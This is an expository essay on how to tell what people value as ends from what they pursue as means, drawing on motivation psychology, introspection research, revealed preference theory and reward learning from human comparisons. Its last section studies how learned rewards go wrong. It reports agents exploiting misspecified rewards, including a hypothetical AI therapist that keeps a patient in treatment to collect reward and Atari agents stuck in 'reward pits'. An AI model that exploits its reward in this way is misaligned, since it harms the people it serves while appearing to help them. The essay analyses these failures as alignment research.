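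*Beyond Reinforcement* (Ryan, Ryan and Di Domenico, 2019) describes Deci's procedure. Twenty-four people came to three sessions to work on puzzles, fitting blocks together to match pictured shapes. Halfway through the first and third sessions, the experimenter left the room for eight minutes on a pretext. People could continue with the puzzles, read magazines or do whatever they liked, while someone secretly timed how long they spent on the puzzles. In the second session, Deci offered half of them a dollar for each puzzle they solved. In the third, he told them the money had run out.

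The people Deci had paid spent less of the final break on the puzzles than they had in the first session, and the unpaid group's time did not fall as much. Deci concluded that payment had reduced their interest. He reasoned that someone who starts an activity because it is interesting may come to see it as something she does for the money, and so have less reason to do it when the money stops. The result was only marginally significant, and Ryan and colleagues doubt that a journal would publish it today.

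In his second experiment, Deci studied two teams of four headline writers at a college newspaper and paid one team 50 cents a headline for three weeks. After the payments stopped, the unpaid team kept getting faster, while the team he had paid improved little. He took speed as a sign of interest, which is questionable, because a writer who enjoys her work might also linger over it. In a third experiment, he praised some people for their work on the puzzles, and they stayed interested, while the interest of those he didn't praise declined.

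In 1973, Lepper, Greene and Nisbett tested the effect with schoolchildren and a drawing activity they expected the children to enjoy. They promised some of the children a "good player award" for drawing. Days later, when no award was offered, these children spent significantly less time drawing than children who had never been told about one.

Warneken and Tomasello found something similar in children of about 20 months who helped adults pick up dropped objects or reach distant ones. Each time they helped, some children received a cube that worked a musical toy, others received praise and others got no response. When the children later had another chance to help, those who had received cubes helped less than the other two groups. If the children had been helping only for rewards, receiving them could hardly have reduced their later help, so the result suggests that they already had some other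 motive. That motive need not have been concern for the adult, since the children may have enjoyed fetching things.

### The dispute over rewards

Cameron and Pierce combined the available experiments in 1994 and concluded that rewards do little damage to interest and that the effect hardly matters for education. Deci, Koestner and Ryan (1999), in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Experiments Examining the Effects of Extrinsic Rewards*, combined 128 studies and disagreed. They found that rewards reduced the average time people freely spent on a task by 0.40 standard deviations (d) when given for working on it, 0.36 for finishing it and 0.28 for doing it well. Deci, Koestner and Ryan (2001), in *Extrinsic Rewards and Intrinsic Motivation in Education*, called Cameron and Pierce's analysis seriously flawed.

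In 1996, Eisenberger and Cameron called the damage from rewards a myth. Ryan and colleagues write that the 1999 review traced this conclusion to wrong figures and misclassified studies, and they regard that review as the standard account. But Richard Ryan also co-wrote the 1999 review, and Cameron and colleagues published another analysis with very different conclusions in 2001.

*When do extrinsic rewards undermine intrinsic motivation?* (Lehtivuori, 2023) combined 142 experiments in two analyses and mostly supports Deci's side. Rewards of all kinds together reduced free-choice time by 0.28 standard deviations. If times follow a bell curve, the average rewarded person spends less time on the task than about 61% of unrewarded people. Expected rewards reduced it by 0.41. Unexpected rewards and rewards that didn't depend on doing the task had no clear effect, and positive feedback increased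 it by 0.33. Rewards therefore seem to undermine motivation only when people do the task to get them.

But rewards had much less effect on how interesting people said the task was. Only rewards for working on the task clearly reduced reported interest, by 0.16, and rewards for doing well increased it slightly. If free-choice time measured only enjoyment, the two measures should have changed together more closely. Someone who has just earned a dollar a puzzle may pick up a magazine because she resents solving puzzles for nothing, or because she has had enough of them for one day, even though she likes them as much as before.

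The measure can also make instrumental behaviour look intrinsically motivated. Ryan and colleagues point out that people in the middle of an experiment may still feel they have to perform. Someone who practises during the break to do better afterwards is treating the puzzles as a means. Deci's later experiments placed the free period after the task, which made this less likely.

These findings make it hard to test the student with money. An observer might pay her for each chapter for a month, then stop paying and watch what she does. If she studies less than she did before the payments began, the payments may have caused the drop, so the observer would learn little about why she was studying at the start.

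### Why the same observation points both ways

Researchers who study interest and researchers who study habit each choose tasks that make the other explanation unlikely. A few sessions with a new puzzle leave little time for a habit to form, so Deci could reasonably attribute continued play to interest. Pressing a lever thousands of times seems unlikely to be much fun, so researchers on animal learning attribute continued pressing to habit. That assumption isn't entirely safe, because rats and monkeys explore and handle objects without any reward, and some animals have given up food for the chance to do so. The effect of overtraining is better evidence of habit, since there is no obvious reason for a rat to enjoy its thousandth press more than its hundredth.

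The student's case has neither safeguard. She has studied for years, so she has had time to form a habit, and people often enjoy studying. Her carrying on after the cancellation is therefore weak evidence for either explanation, and an observer needs to find a situation in which the two lead to different behaviour.

### Means that become ends

She may also have begun studying for the exam and then come to value studying for its own sake. John Stuart Mill described such a change in *Utilitarianism* (1861). People first want money for what it buys, but many come to want it for itself, and their desire to own it can grow even as they want fewer of the things it could buy. Mill thought money had then become part of what these people counted as happiness. He distinguished this from habit, which can lead people to keep doing what they no longer desire.

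In 1937, the psychologist Gordon Allport gave the name "functional autonomy" to motives that have become independent of the needs they grew out of. A sailor who went to sea to earn a living may long for the sea after retiring in comfort. A craftsman may take care over his work even when neither his income nor anyone's praise depends on it. Allport later divided these motives into routines and addictions that keep themselves going, and interests and values that have become part of who a person is.

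Only the second form is intrinsic value in the sense used here, so evidence that a motive has outlasted its origin doesn't show that it has become an end. An apparent end may also serve a purpose that the observer has missed. The miser's money may still make him feel safe, and the craftsman may fear losing his reputation among people he will never meet.

The student's past can therefore explain how she came to study, but it can't settle why she studies now.

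### Looking for a new route

A habit ties an act to a cue, while someone who wants an outcome can pursue it in ways she has never used before. An observer can therefore distinguish the two by blocking the usual act and leaving another way to the outcome open. Suppose a student studies at a library that closes for a month with her books locked inside, and a lecturer across town gives free evening talks on the same subject. If she wants to learn the subject, she has a reason to find the talks, but if she studies only from habit, she has no such reason and will probably spend her evenings on something else.

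The observer can also do the reverse, by leaving the act and the cue in place and removing the outcome, for instance by giving her only books she knows by heart. Combining both tests with a longer wait separates three explanations of why she still studies after the exam is cancelled:

| Situation | Habit | Wants to learn | Stored value from the exam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Library closed, talks across town | Doesn't look for them | Goes to the talks | Doesn't look for them |
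| Usual desk, only familiar books | Opens them anyway | Loses interest | Opens them at first |
| Months of ordinary evenings without an exam | Carries on while the cues remain | Carries on | Stops |

A field experiment that de Wit and colleagues describe offers some support for this approach. Researchers gave people stale popcorn. In a cinema, those who reported a strong habit of eating popcorn there ate more than others, but in a meeting room the strength of their habit made no such difference. If they had simply liked popcorn enough not to mind it stale, they should have eaten more in the meeting room too. However, people reported their own habits, and a meeting room differs from a cinema in more ways than its cues. The experiment also changed only the place and did not offer people a new way to get popcorn.

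The test needs care when the agent values the act itself. A student who loves working through problems on paper may have no interest in talks, because they don't give her what she enjoys. The observer should then keep the activity the same and change its surroundings, for example by seeing whether she takes problems to work on during a long train journey. Any new route to learning should also be easy and familiar enough for her to consider. If the talks are an hour away, or she hasn't heard of them, she may stay at home even though she wants to learn.

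A student who needs to pass the exam will also look for talks when the library closes, so the observer should run this test only after finding out that the exam no longer matters to the student.

Cues can also lead people to pursue an outcome they don't currently want. In some experiments, people learn to press one key for popcorn and another for M&Ms, and separately learn that a certain picture goes with popcorn. When the picture appears, they tend to press the popcorn key, although they never practised pressing it in response to the picture. They seem to do this even after the researchers have devalued the popcorn, though without the picture they do take the loss of value into account. If posters for the talks show the textbook she has used for years, her attendance may partly be a response to the reminder, so the observer should also check whether she looks for a way to learn without such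 a reminder.

### A smoker who would always smoke

A long-term smoker might keep smoking in almost any situation an observer could arrange, even if there were a treatment that worked for everyone. He may not believe that smoking is bad for him, or he may be convinced that he would start again whatever he did. A model in which he values smoking predicts his behaviour well. But many people would hesitate to say that he values it, and a helper would be wrong to offer him cigarettes as a kindness.

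If Bob's usual shop is closed, he may drive to another one or ask a stranger for a cigarette. He may light some cigarettes out of habit, such as the one after dinner, but habit alone doesn't explain a search through unfamiliar streets. The search suggests that he wants a cigarette at that moment, but it doesn't settle whether he values smoking for its own sake.

Bob may want a cigarette only to relieve a craving, in which case smoking is a means. To find out, an observer would have to see what he does after the craving has gone. Offering him a treatment for the craving is not enough, because his refusal may show only that he expects it to fail. If the treatment succeeds and he no longer wants cigarettes, he may have smoked only for relief, or the treatment may also have removed a real liking for them. Similarly, a drug that made a student indifferent to her subject wouldn't show that she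 had never enjoyed it.

In *Demonstrating and disrupting well-learned habits*, Webb and colleagues trained people on a laboratory task for five days, then disrupted the resulting habit with plans of the form "if this happens, I will do that". The same kind of plan did not break the habits of smokers who wanted to stop. They kept smoking, so their smoking alone was a poor guide to everything they wanted.

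One could insist that Bob prefers smoking and is mistaken if he believes otherwise. That view makes his preferences easy to read from his choices, but a helper would still need to know whether he would be glad to lose the desire to smoke. Two smokers could buy the same cigarettes in every situation and differ on this. People who know Bob would judge it from what they know about addiction and what he tells them.

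## What people say they want

Asking people what they want can reveal things an observer would otherwise miss. Bob can tell a friend whether he would be glad to lose the desire to smoke, although nothing he buys would show it. The student can say why she studies, and what she would do if the college abolished exams for good, which may never happen. Once she has given a reason, an observer can ask for the reason behind it.

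Researchers can also ask people what they want without first listing the possible answers. The experiments on altruism could rule out only the egoistic ends their designers had thought of. CGIAR's *User guide to means end chain analysis*, written for an international partnership of agricultural research centres, recommends open questions because farmers may mention motives that researchers couldn't have imagined.

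### Asking "why?" until the answers stop

Market researchers have turned repeated questioning into a method called laddering. AQR's *Laddering* traces it to the psychologist George Kelly, who studied the themes through which people interpret their lives. In 1982, Jonathan Gutman proposed the theory behind it, that consumers see products as means to their values or goals. *Means end theory and laddering technique* gives the example of a trekking bike. The bike is light, so it rolls better, so the rider exerts herself less, which she connects with being physically fit. Reynolds and Gutman's *Laddering Theory, Method, Analysis, and Interpretation* (1988) applied the method to advertising. In CGIAR's version, the interviewer may ask only which of two things someone prefers and why this is important to her.

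Suppose the student says that she prefers an evening with her books to an evening out. Each further "why?" produces a claim that an observer could test:

| Her answer | A test |
|---|---|
| "I remember the material" | Give her an easier way to remember it |
| "I need it to pass the exam" | Guarantee her the pass |
| "Passing will get me a job" | Offer her the job whatever her result |
| "With a job I could leave home" | Give her enough money to leave now |
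| "I want to run my own life" | She has no further reason to give |

If her answers are true, she values independence as an end and everything before it in the chain as a means. Her answers also save an observer work by suggesting which outcomes to try guaranteeing first.

But the last answer isn't always an end. AQR warns that laddering can be very intrusive and stressful. A student who wants to impress her father may stop at "I want a good job" because she would rather not talk about him. Or she may stop at "independence" because it sounds like an answer nobody will question.

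The questions can also lead her to keep giving reasons after she has named something she wants for its own sake. Suppose she studies because she enjoys it, and the interviewer asks why enjoyment matters to her. She may reply that it keeps her cheerful, and that being cheerful keeps her healthy. Both claims could be true without having anything to do with why she studies. The interviewer could check by asking whether she would still want the enjoyment if it did nothing for her health.

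In other answers, people describe an activity as part of something rather than a means to it. Someone who says they study "because that's what a serious student does" is describing studying as part of being a serious student, so a chart of causes and effects would put studying in the wrong place.

In the survey that the psychologist Milton Rokeach described in *The Nature of Human Values* (1973), people rank 18 "terminal" values, such as freedom, wisdom and a comfortable life, and then 18 "instrumental" values, such as being honest, ambitious or polite. Despite the labels, the lists separate states of life from ways of behaving. Someone may care about honesty for its own sake and want a comfortable life only so that she has time to paint. Her rankings would show how much each value matters to her compared with others on the same list, but the survey doesn't ask what she wants any of them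 for.

### Reasons people could not have observed

All these methods assume that people know why they act, but Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* that they often don't. In one of their studies, 52 passers-by in a shop judged which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best. The pairs were identical, but people chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when asked for reasons, and nearly everyone denied that it might have mattered when asked directly.

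In another study, 81 students memorised pairs of words. Memorising "ocean" and "moon", for example, made them more likely to answer "Tide" when later asked to name a detergent. Pairs like this doubled the frequency of the related answers from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students remembered nearly all the pairs, but they explained their answers in other ways, such as by saying that their mothers used Tide.

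Nisbett and Wilson concluded that when people explain their own responses, they usually judge what would plausibly cause such a response, as a stranger might, rather than remember what happened in their minds. Nisbett and Bellows tested this by having women read a long file on a job applicant and rate her. They varied five facts about the applicant, including whether she was attractive, had excellent academic credentials or had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk. The women said how each fact had affected their ratings, and other people who hadn't seen the file guessed the effects.

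For ratings of intelligence, the readers' reports correlated at 0.94 with the real effects, but the outsiders' guesses correlated at 0.98. For liking, sympathy and flexibility, the readers' correlations were −0.31, 0.14 and 0.11, and the outsiders again did about as well. The readers may therefore have been right about intelligence only because everyone knows what should affect such a judgement. But critics who reanalysed the data found evidence that the readers had some access to their own thinking.

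Nisbett and Wilson admitted that they had mostly picked situations where they expected people to be wrong. They also accepted that people might have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish, or might have named a cause that mattered more. They expected people to report causes accurately when the real cause is plausible and easy to notice, and there are few other plausible causes.

A further limit, which matters more for telling ends from means, is that the experiments concern what influenced a judgement, and an influence need not be an aim. A shopper can be right that she wanted the best pair of stockings and wrong about why one pair looked best. Nisbett and Wilson allow that a person may know what she was trying to do when an observer doesn't. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) makes the related objection that sceptical readings of the stocking study confuse the causes of a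 decision process with the process itself.

So the student may correctly report that she wants to pass without realising that clearing the dinner table triggers her habit of studying. Even her stated purpose needs checking, because any stranger would guess that she wants to pass. Nisbett and Wilson suggest comparing her report with an informed outsider's guess, and the report is evidence of self-knowledge only if it is more accurate.

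Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, compared the weight people said they gave each feature of an option with the weight estimated from their choices. In three of their studies, people made 100 choices between homes to rent or films to watch, with nine features varying each time, and then reported their weights. The average correlation between reported and estimated weights was 0.80 and 0.86 in the two studies of homes, and 0.57 in the study of films. About half the people choosing homes had used a single feature, which made their weights easy to report, but excluding people who used a single feature lowered the correlations only to 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52.

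Observers who had seen all of a person's choices and were paid for accuracy were worse than the person herself at identifying which features mattered to her. People therefore seem to know something about their choices that they don't learn from watching themselves. This is good evidence that they know which features they care about, but not that they know why. A renter who correctly reports that the kitchen mattered most may want to cook in it or to impress her guests.

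### Defending choices never made

In another kind of experiment, researchers give people something they didn't choose and ask why they chose it. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph, then asked the participant why they had chosen it. People noticed the switch at the time in 46 of 354 such trials, or 13%. The researchers put the figure at no more than 26% when they included what people said later.

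People explained the swapped choices with as much confidence, detail and emotion as their real ones. Some mentioned features that only the rejected face had, so these reasons could not have led to the original choice. Others described the face they had actually picked, which suggests that some of the original reasons had survived. The researchers called the effect "choice blindness". Hall et al. (2010), in *Magic at the Marketplace*, found the same effect with jam and tea. Shoppers noticed no more than a third of the swaps overall, and no more than half even when the jams tasted as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit.

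In these experiments, silence counts as failing to notice. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, suspected that many people notice and say nothing. They showed 41 people pairs of colour photographs, swapped eight of each person's choices and measured their pupils. Afterwards, they revealed that there had been swaps and asked people to pick out the swapped pairs. People had objected to 56% of the swaps at the time, and the total rose to 92% when the swaps they identified later were included. Their pupils also widened more after swaps they hadn't mentioned than after ordinary trials, as pupils do when people are surprised.

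Ten people never objected to a swap, yet they later picked out an average of 6.7 of their eight. Nine of the ten said they had thought the swaps were part of the experiment. A second experiment, which used black-and-white faces as much of the earlier research had, gave weaker support, with people picking out only 29% of the swaps they hadn't reported. Grassi and colleagues caution that people may have other reasons for staying silent when an experimenter performs a card trick in front of them.

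These results weaken the claim that people don't know what they chose, but they don't make people's explanations much more reliable. Eight of the ten people who stayed silent said they had given reasons for the picture on the screen even though they knew or suspected it wasn't the one they had chosen. Similarly, a student might go along with an interviewer who assumes she loves her subject.

In *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* (2017), Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues secretly reversed people's answers to policy questions shortly before Argentina's 2015 presidential election. In face-to-face interviews, people noticed 40% of the reversals, and more when they had felt strongly about the statement. The researchers then told them that their answers put them closer to the other candidate, but none of those who had named a candidate switched. In a larger online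 version, people left 55% of the reversed answers unchanged, but were less confident in them than in their real answers.

So the voters' main preference was more stable than their answers on the issues that supposedly supported it. But people don't always notice more swaps when a choice matters to them personally. In *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, adolescents noticed 11% of swaps at the time if the choice was relevant to them and 10% if it wasn't.

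Answering questions about what they want can also change what people want. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* (Taya, Gupta and colleagues, 2014) describes earlier findings that people came to like an option more after it was presented as their choice, even though they had rejected it. A student who spends an hour in an interview explaining why she loves chemistry may end up liking it a little more.

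### Saying and paying

Economists have another reason to distrust what people say they would do. To value something without a market price, such as a protected wood, they often ask people how much they would pay for it. When researchers compare these answers with real payments for the same thing, the answers are usually higher, a gap economists call hypothetical bias. In 2005, James Murphy and colleagues combined 28 studies and found that the median ratio of stated to real payments was 1.35. The mean ratio was about 2.6 because a few studies found very large gaps.

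Someone who says she would give 30 dollars and then gives 20 may still want to protect the wood for the reason she states. The bias is mainly in how much she says she wants it. But part of the extra 10 dollars may come from the pleasure of sounding generous, and an observer who took her answer at face value would attribute that part to her concern for the wood.

A student can say "I would study even if there were no exam" without giving anything up. An observer could test this by asking her to pay a deposit for a demanding course with no exam. If she pays and attends, her statement becomes more credible, although she may have another reason for going, such as a friend in the class.

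### Is preference anything beyond choice?

Some economists avoid these problems by leaving testimony out. In 1938, Paul Samuelson proposed basing the theory of consumer behaviour on what people buy, without appealing to utility as something in their minds. His central condition, which economists call the weak axiom of revealed preference, is that if a shopper buys bundle A when she could have afforded bundle B, she doesn't buy B at another time when she could have afforded A. Her purchase of A reveals that she prefers it to B.

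Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer defended this approach in *The Case for Mindless Economics* (2008). On their view, saying that the student prefers studying to going out means that she would choose studying if she could do either. Economists want to know how choices respond to prices, incomes and rules. Evidence about feelings or brain activity can't refute a theory that makes no claims about them.

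On this view, the difference between ends and means is real only where it affects choices. If a guaranteed pass would stop one student from studying but not another, the two have different preferences. But if two accounts of a student's rewards differ only by shaping, no choice could distinguish them, so there is nothing more to find out. The view also counts a student who opens her books purely from habit as preferring to study.

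The philosopher Daniel Hausman objects that choices depend on beliefs as well as preferences. Romeo takes poison because he believes that Juliet is dead. Anyone who looked only at his action and the options he really had would conclude that he preferred death to a life with her. The student who revises from an outdated book is also acting on a false belief, and has no preference for the old syllabus.

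Amartya Sen describes a case in which the options change what someone believes. A man accepts a distant acquaintance's invitation to tea when the alternative is to stay away. If the acquaintance offers him a choice of tea or cocaine, the man stays away. His choices look inconsistent, but he has learned something about his host from the second invitation. Sen also points out that people follow rules of conduct, so a guest who leaves the last apple in the bowl may well want it.

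Johanna Thoma's *In Defence of Revealed Preference Theory* (2021) argues that objections about belief show only that economists must take account of an agent's beliefs when they describe the options. Romeo, for example, chose death over what he believed would be a life without Juliet. His preference can still be a pattern in his choices, as long as the economist describes his options as he saw them.

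This is a reasonable defence of the economists' method, but it depends on letting the observer refer to beliefs, which is what matters most here. An observer who couldn't refer to beliefs couldn't say what makes studying a means. One who can is also able to change them and see whether the choice changes, as with the false report about the syllabus. The observer would ordinarily find out what the student believes about her exam by asking her.

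Hausman takes preferences to be total comparative evaluations, which rank options in light of everything the person considers relevant. On this view, what she says and what she does are both evidence of the same state of mind. But even a complete ranking wouldn't identify her ends, because it doesn't include her reasons for ranking one option above another.

### Choosing after long thought

If quick answers and everyday choices can both mislead, an observer might give more weight to choices people make after careful thought. Some researchers who try to infer human values suggest that the more time and effort people put into a decision, the better it tends to reflect what they value. Bob could read about the treatments, talk to people who have quit smoking and try a month without cigarettes before he decides.

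This would probably help, because he would have time to correct false beliefs, such as the belief that he will start again whatever he does, and he would be deciding when he isn't craving a cigarette. Similarly, a student who has spent a term away from college can compare two ways of living that she has tried.

Thinking about reasons doesn't always help, however. In 1993, Timothy Wilson and colleagues let students choose a poster to take home. Those who had first written down why they liked or disliked the posters tended to choose different posters from the other students and were less satisfied with them a few weeks later. Perhaps they had chosen the posters that were easiest to justify. *On making the right choice* (Nieuwenstein, Wierenga and colleagues, 2015) reviewed dozens of experiments on whether people choose better after a distraction than after conscious thought. The earlier results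 were mixed, and the paper's own large replication found no advantage for distraction. These experiments need a correct answer, such as the car with the best listed features, so they can't show which choice fits a person's own ends.

Someone also has to decide what counts as good reflection. Bob might reach one conclusion after a month with former smokers and another after a month alone. Long reflection may give him new values as well as reveal old ones. Treating one of these conclusions as what he wanted all along is a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann described.

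The assumption may be sensible for a friend deciding whether to offer Bob a cigarette, but it could mislead an observer who wants to know his intrinsic values. Bob may like smoking for its own sake and, after long thought, wish that he didn't. His considered choice to give up would then show which of his desires he endorses, but smoking would still be one of his ends.

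## Learning rewards from human comparisons

People find it easier to say which of two things they prefer than to explain why, so AI developers show them pairs of short stretches of a system's behaviour, ask which they prefer, and calculate a reward function from the answers. Skalse and colleagues proved that such comparisons can fully reveal a reward function, but their proof assumes that people judge each stretch only by the reward inside it. Someone who also considers what a stretch will lead to may prefer it as a means to something else, and the usual calculation will then treat it as an end.

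### From choices to a reward function

*Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (Christiano et al., 2017) popularised the method. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike et al., 2018) then used it to train agents on nine video games without showing them the score. An annotator watched two clips of an agent playing, each about 1.7 seconds long, and chose the better one. A neural network learned to give every screen a reward that would explain the annotator's choices, and the agent learned to maximise this reward. The researchers repeated the cycle as the agent improved, using up to 6,800 comparisons for each game.

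The calculation needs a rule that connects rewards with choices. The usual rule gives each clip a score and assumes that a person chooses clip A over clip B with probability

1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B)).

This is Boltzmann-rational choice between two options. The person chooses A half the time if the scores are equal, 73% of the time if A's score is higher by 1, and 88% of the time if it is higher by 2. Training adjusts the network's rewards to make the actual choices as probable as possible.

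Whether the method can tell means from ends depends on what goes into the score. For a stretch that starts in state s₀ and finishes in state s_T, these are two possibilities:

| Score | Formula |
|---|---|
| Partial return | Σ r(s_t) |
| Bootstrapped return | Σ r(s_t) + V(s_T) |

In both formulas, Σ adds up the rewards of the steps before s_T. V(s_T) is the reward the person expects from the final state onward. The standard method uses the partial return, which leaves out V(s_T).

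### How a means turns into an end

Suppose the student compares a clip of an evening spent studying, which leaves her prepared for the exam, with a clip of an idle evening. With the same rewards as before, she would prefer the idle evening if she considered only the evenings themselves. But she will probably also consider the exam, which adds 9 and makes the evening of study worth 8 to her.

The partial return leaves out the 9 that she expects after the clip ends, so it can explain her choices only if studying itself is worth 8 more than idling. When she compares sitting the exam with skipping it, nothing further follows either choice, so the calculation correctly finds a difference of 10. The inferred rewards describe a student who loves studying and also wants to sit the exam.

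A helper with these rewards would do no harm at first, because it would have her study and sit the exam, as she wants. The error would show if the college changed the syllabus and her books became useless. The helper would still assign a reward of 8 to each evening of study, although she would now rather idle.

Marklund and colleagues prove a general version of this for rewards that depend only on the current state. Suppose a person compares two steps from the same state s, one leading to state x and the other to state y. She scores them by bootstrapped return, as r(s) + V(x) and r(s) + V(y). The reward r(s) cancels, so her choice depends only on V(x) − V(y).

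In this proof, the fitted formula also counts the reward of the state a step reaches, so it models the same choice using the difference between the learned rewards of x and y. With unlimited data, the best fit makes this difference equal to the difference between the values of x and y. If comparisons like this link all the states, directly or through other states, the learned reward is the value function plus a constant. Each state's learned reward then reflects what the person expects from there onward, even if the state itself is unpleasant.

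In the three-state world described earlier, crediting the means with 1 instead of −1 was enough to make an agent stay there. Comparisons of single steps produce a much larger error. The learned rewards are 0 for waiting, 18.6 for the means and 19.8 for the end. Under these rewards, going round the circuit, which takes 102 steps on average, earns (18.6 + 19.8)/102, or about 0.38 a step, while staying at the means earns 18.6 a step. The agent therefore stays at the means, where the true reward is −1 a step.

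If each attempt to leave the waiting state has a one-in-a-hundred chance of succeeding, the same thing happens whenever the reward for the end is more than about 1.01. Since the means carries a penalty of 1, that covers almost every case in which the end is worth reaching.

Longer clips reduce the error because they contain more reward, while the expectation is still counted only once, at the end. Marklund and colleagues expect the reward learned from longer clips to be a mixture of reward and value. But in this world, a mixture of about 6% value and 94% reward is enough to make the agent stay.

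### When the error does damage

The damage depends on the two conditions named at the start, that the agent can rarely return to the end and that it can linger at a poorly rewarded means. Marklund and colleagues describe a hypothetical AI therapist that meets both. Patients with obsessive compulsive disorder may wash their hands repeatedly, and a therapist might ask them to resist for a minute at first, then for longer as they improve. A reward function learned from choices between transcripts is likely to reward each short success. A cured patient no longer needs the therapist, so the system could collect more reward by repeating the one-minute exercise indefinitely than by curing the patient. A careful company would notice and correct this, but the system might then settle on some other means.

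The proof that the learned reward becomes the value function applies to any world with finitely many states, if people compare single steps and the data are unlimited. The proof of severe damage covers only the three-state world and treats the confusion as an exact weighted average of reward and value. Marklund and colleagues think this definition is probably too strict for real learned rewards. Experiments are therefore needed to find out how often the failure happens in practice.

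### The agent at the top of the ladder

In the game Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to climb a ladder on the way to a key. According to Marklund and colleagues, one of the agents in the 2018 Atari study climbed to the top rung and stayed there indefinitely. They use the two conditions to explain this behaviour. The agent can return to the top rung as often as it likes, but it can finish the level only once, after which there is no more reward to earn.

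In his lecture notes *Reward Learning*, Van Roy (2025) gives the same explanation and says that people supplied the comparisons. He credits the case to the 2017 study, but Ibarz and colleagues list Montezuma's Revenge among three games they added to those used in earlier work.

The ladder is weaker evidence for this explanation than it seems. Persistent failures of this kind appeared only when Ibarz and colleagues took a reward network from a finished run, stopped updating it and trained a new agent on it. The network's comparisons had apparently come from a program that picked whichever clip earned more points. Such a program has no expectations, so it can't have confused a means with an end. Ibarz and colleagues attribute the failures to imprecise timing. The network had learned only roughly when points arrive, and an agent could exploit rewards that came slightly too early or too late.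 A network can apparently learn to reward a means even when every comparison is about the end.

Their experiments with human annotators fit the theory better. The annotators were told to judge only the outcome visible in each clip, but in Pong and Breakout they cared more about hitting the ball, which is a means to scoring, than about scoring itself. The reward learned from their choices sometimes made it worth dropping the ball to get an easy hit when play restarted. The annotators also preferred clips in which an agent seemed to be exploring in a particular direction. This created what Ibarz and colleagues call "reward pits", in which agents repeated the same fruitless behaviour instead of exploring.

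When the researchers kept collecting comparisons during training, such failures didn't last, because an annotator could mark the new behaviour as bad once it became common. This helps when someone can recognise the behaviour as a failure, so it would help less with the AI therapist, whose one-minute exercises look like good treatment in any single clip.

### Judging how good a decision was

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, tested whether people comparing two clips consider what follows each clip. They taught people to steer a delivery van around a grid. Reaching the destination earned 50 dollars, hitting a sheep cost 50, and each stretch of road cost a dollar or two. The participants then compared pairs of short clips. After excluding those who had misunderstood the task, the researchers had 1,812 comparisons from 50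 people.

Among pairs with the same difference in earnings, people still tended to prefer the clip in which the van's position improved more. The correlation was moderate, at about 0.3, but it shows that they weren't judging only by the money earned during the clip.

Knox and colleagues propose scoring a clip by how good its decisions were, measured as the sum of their advantages. The advantage of an act is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes that act and then continues optimally, minus the total it can expect if it acts optimally from the start. The best act has an advantage of 0 and every worse act has a negative one. For the student, studying has an advantage of 0 and idling has −8, while sitting the exam has 0 and skipping it has −10.

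When acts have certain results and there is no discounting, this sum equals

Σ r(s_t) + V\*(s_T) − V\*(s₀),

where V\* is the value of a state under the best possible policy. The formula resembles the bootstrapped return, but it also subtracts the value of the starting state. An unprepared student who studies and a prepared student who sits the exam therefore score the same, because both have made the best available choice. The bootstrapped return favours the prepared student, who is closer to the reward.

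Unlike the advantage, the partial return also rewards luck. A clip in which someone buys a lottery ticket and wins has a high partial return, but buying the ticket has a low advantage because it was a poor decision whatever happened. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either way, depending on their training and on how the researcher asks the question.

The advantage model predicted the van comparisons better than the partial return did, with a prediction error of 0.57 against 0.62. Guessing gives an error of 0.69, so both models were much closer to guessing than to perfect prediction. With enough data, both still led to near-optimal driving. The experiment shows how people compare clips after learning the rewards, but not whether the model could discover ends that people bring with them.

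A follow-up, *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023), examines the case where people judge by advantage but the developer fits a reward model that assumes they judge by partial return. The developer then ends up using the learned advantages as rewards. According to Marklund and colleagues' summary, this preserves the optimal policies if the learned advantages are exact, but agents did poorly in a set of tasks when the advantages were only approximate.

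Even exact advantages are misleading about what an agent values for its own sake. Reward shaping produces them when the potential is the true value function, so using them as rewards preserves the optimal policy in the original environment. But an agent that gets 0 for studying and −8 for idling will keep studying after the syllabus changes, because its reward function records which actions were best before the change but not the reason they were best.

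### What happens when the person is mistaken

The advantage model assumes that people recognise the best decision. Suppose the student doesn't know that the syllabus has changed and says she prefers an evening with her old books. A reward-learning algorithm that takes the change into account and assumes she judges correctly must infer that she likes those books for their own sake.

Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, describe the same problem with a robot looking for treasure on a grid. The treasure is to the right, but a person wrongly believes that a robot leaving the grid on the left will reappear on the right, so she prefers a clip in which it moves left. A learner that uses the advantage model and the correct grid dynamics will infer a large reward at the left edge.

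Marklund and Van Roy suggest fitting the bootstrapped return instead. Their method estimates the reward function and the value function together, and treats the value function as the person's expectations, which may be wrong. In the treasure example, it can attribute her preference for the left edge to what she expects to happen there. In chess, people often choose a clip in which the opponent loses a queen. A learner using this model can assign a high value to that loss and assign reward only to winning.

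### Two routes to the same place

It may seem that nothing in the data could divide a person's preference between reward and expectation. But comparisons of two routes to the same final state can do so. Suppose the student compares these evenings:

| Evening | Reward during it | Expected afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Studies for three hours, ends up prepared | −1 | V(prepared) |
| A friend explains everything in ten minutes, ends up equally prepared | 0 | V(prepared) |

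The expected reward is the same in both rows, so it cancels when the scores are subtracted, leaving only the rewards from the evenings themselves. A student who studies only to pass should choose the friend's explanation about 73% of the time, since its score is 1 higher. A student who gets a reward of 8 from studying itself will almost always choose the three hours. Once the rewards are known, we can infer the student's expectations from comparisons of evenings that end differently.

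This is similar to the test in which the college guarantees everyone a pass, because both hold the end fixed and vary the means. It is easier to run, since the student only has to compare clips and nobody has to change the exam. But she isn't living through either evening, so her answer may not match what she would actually do.

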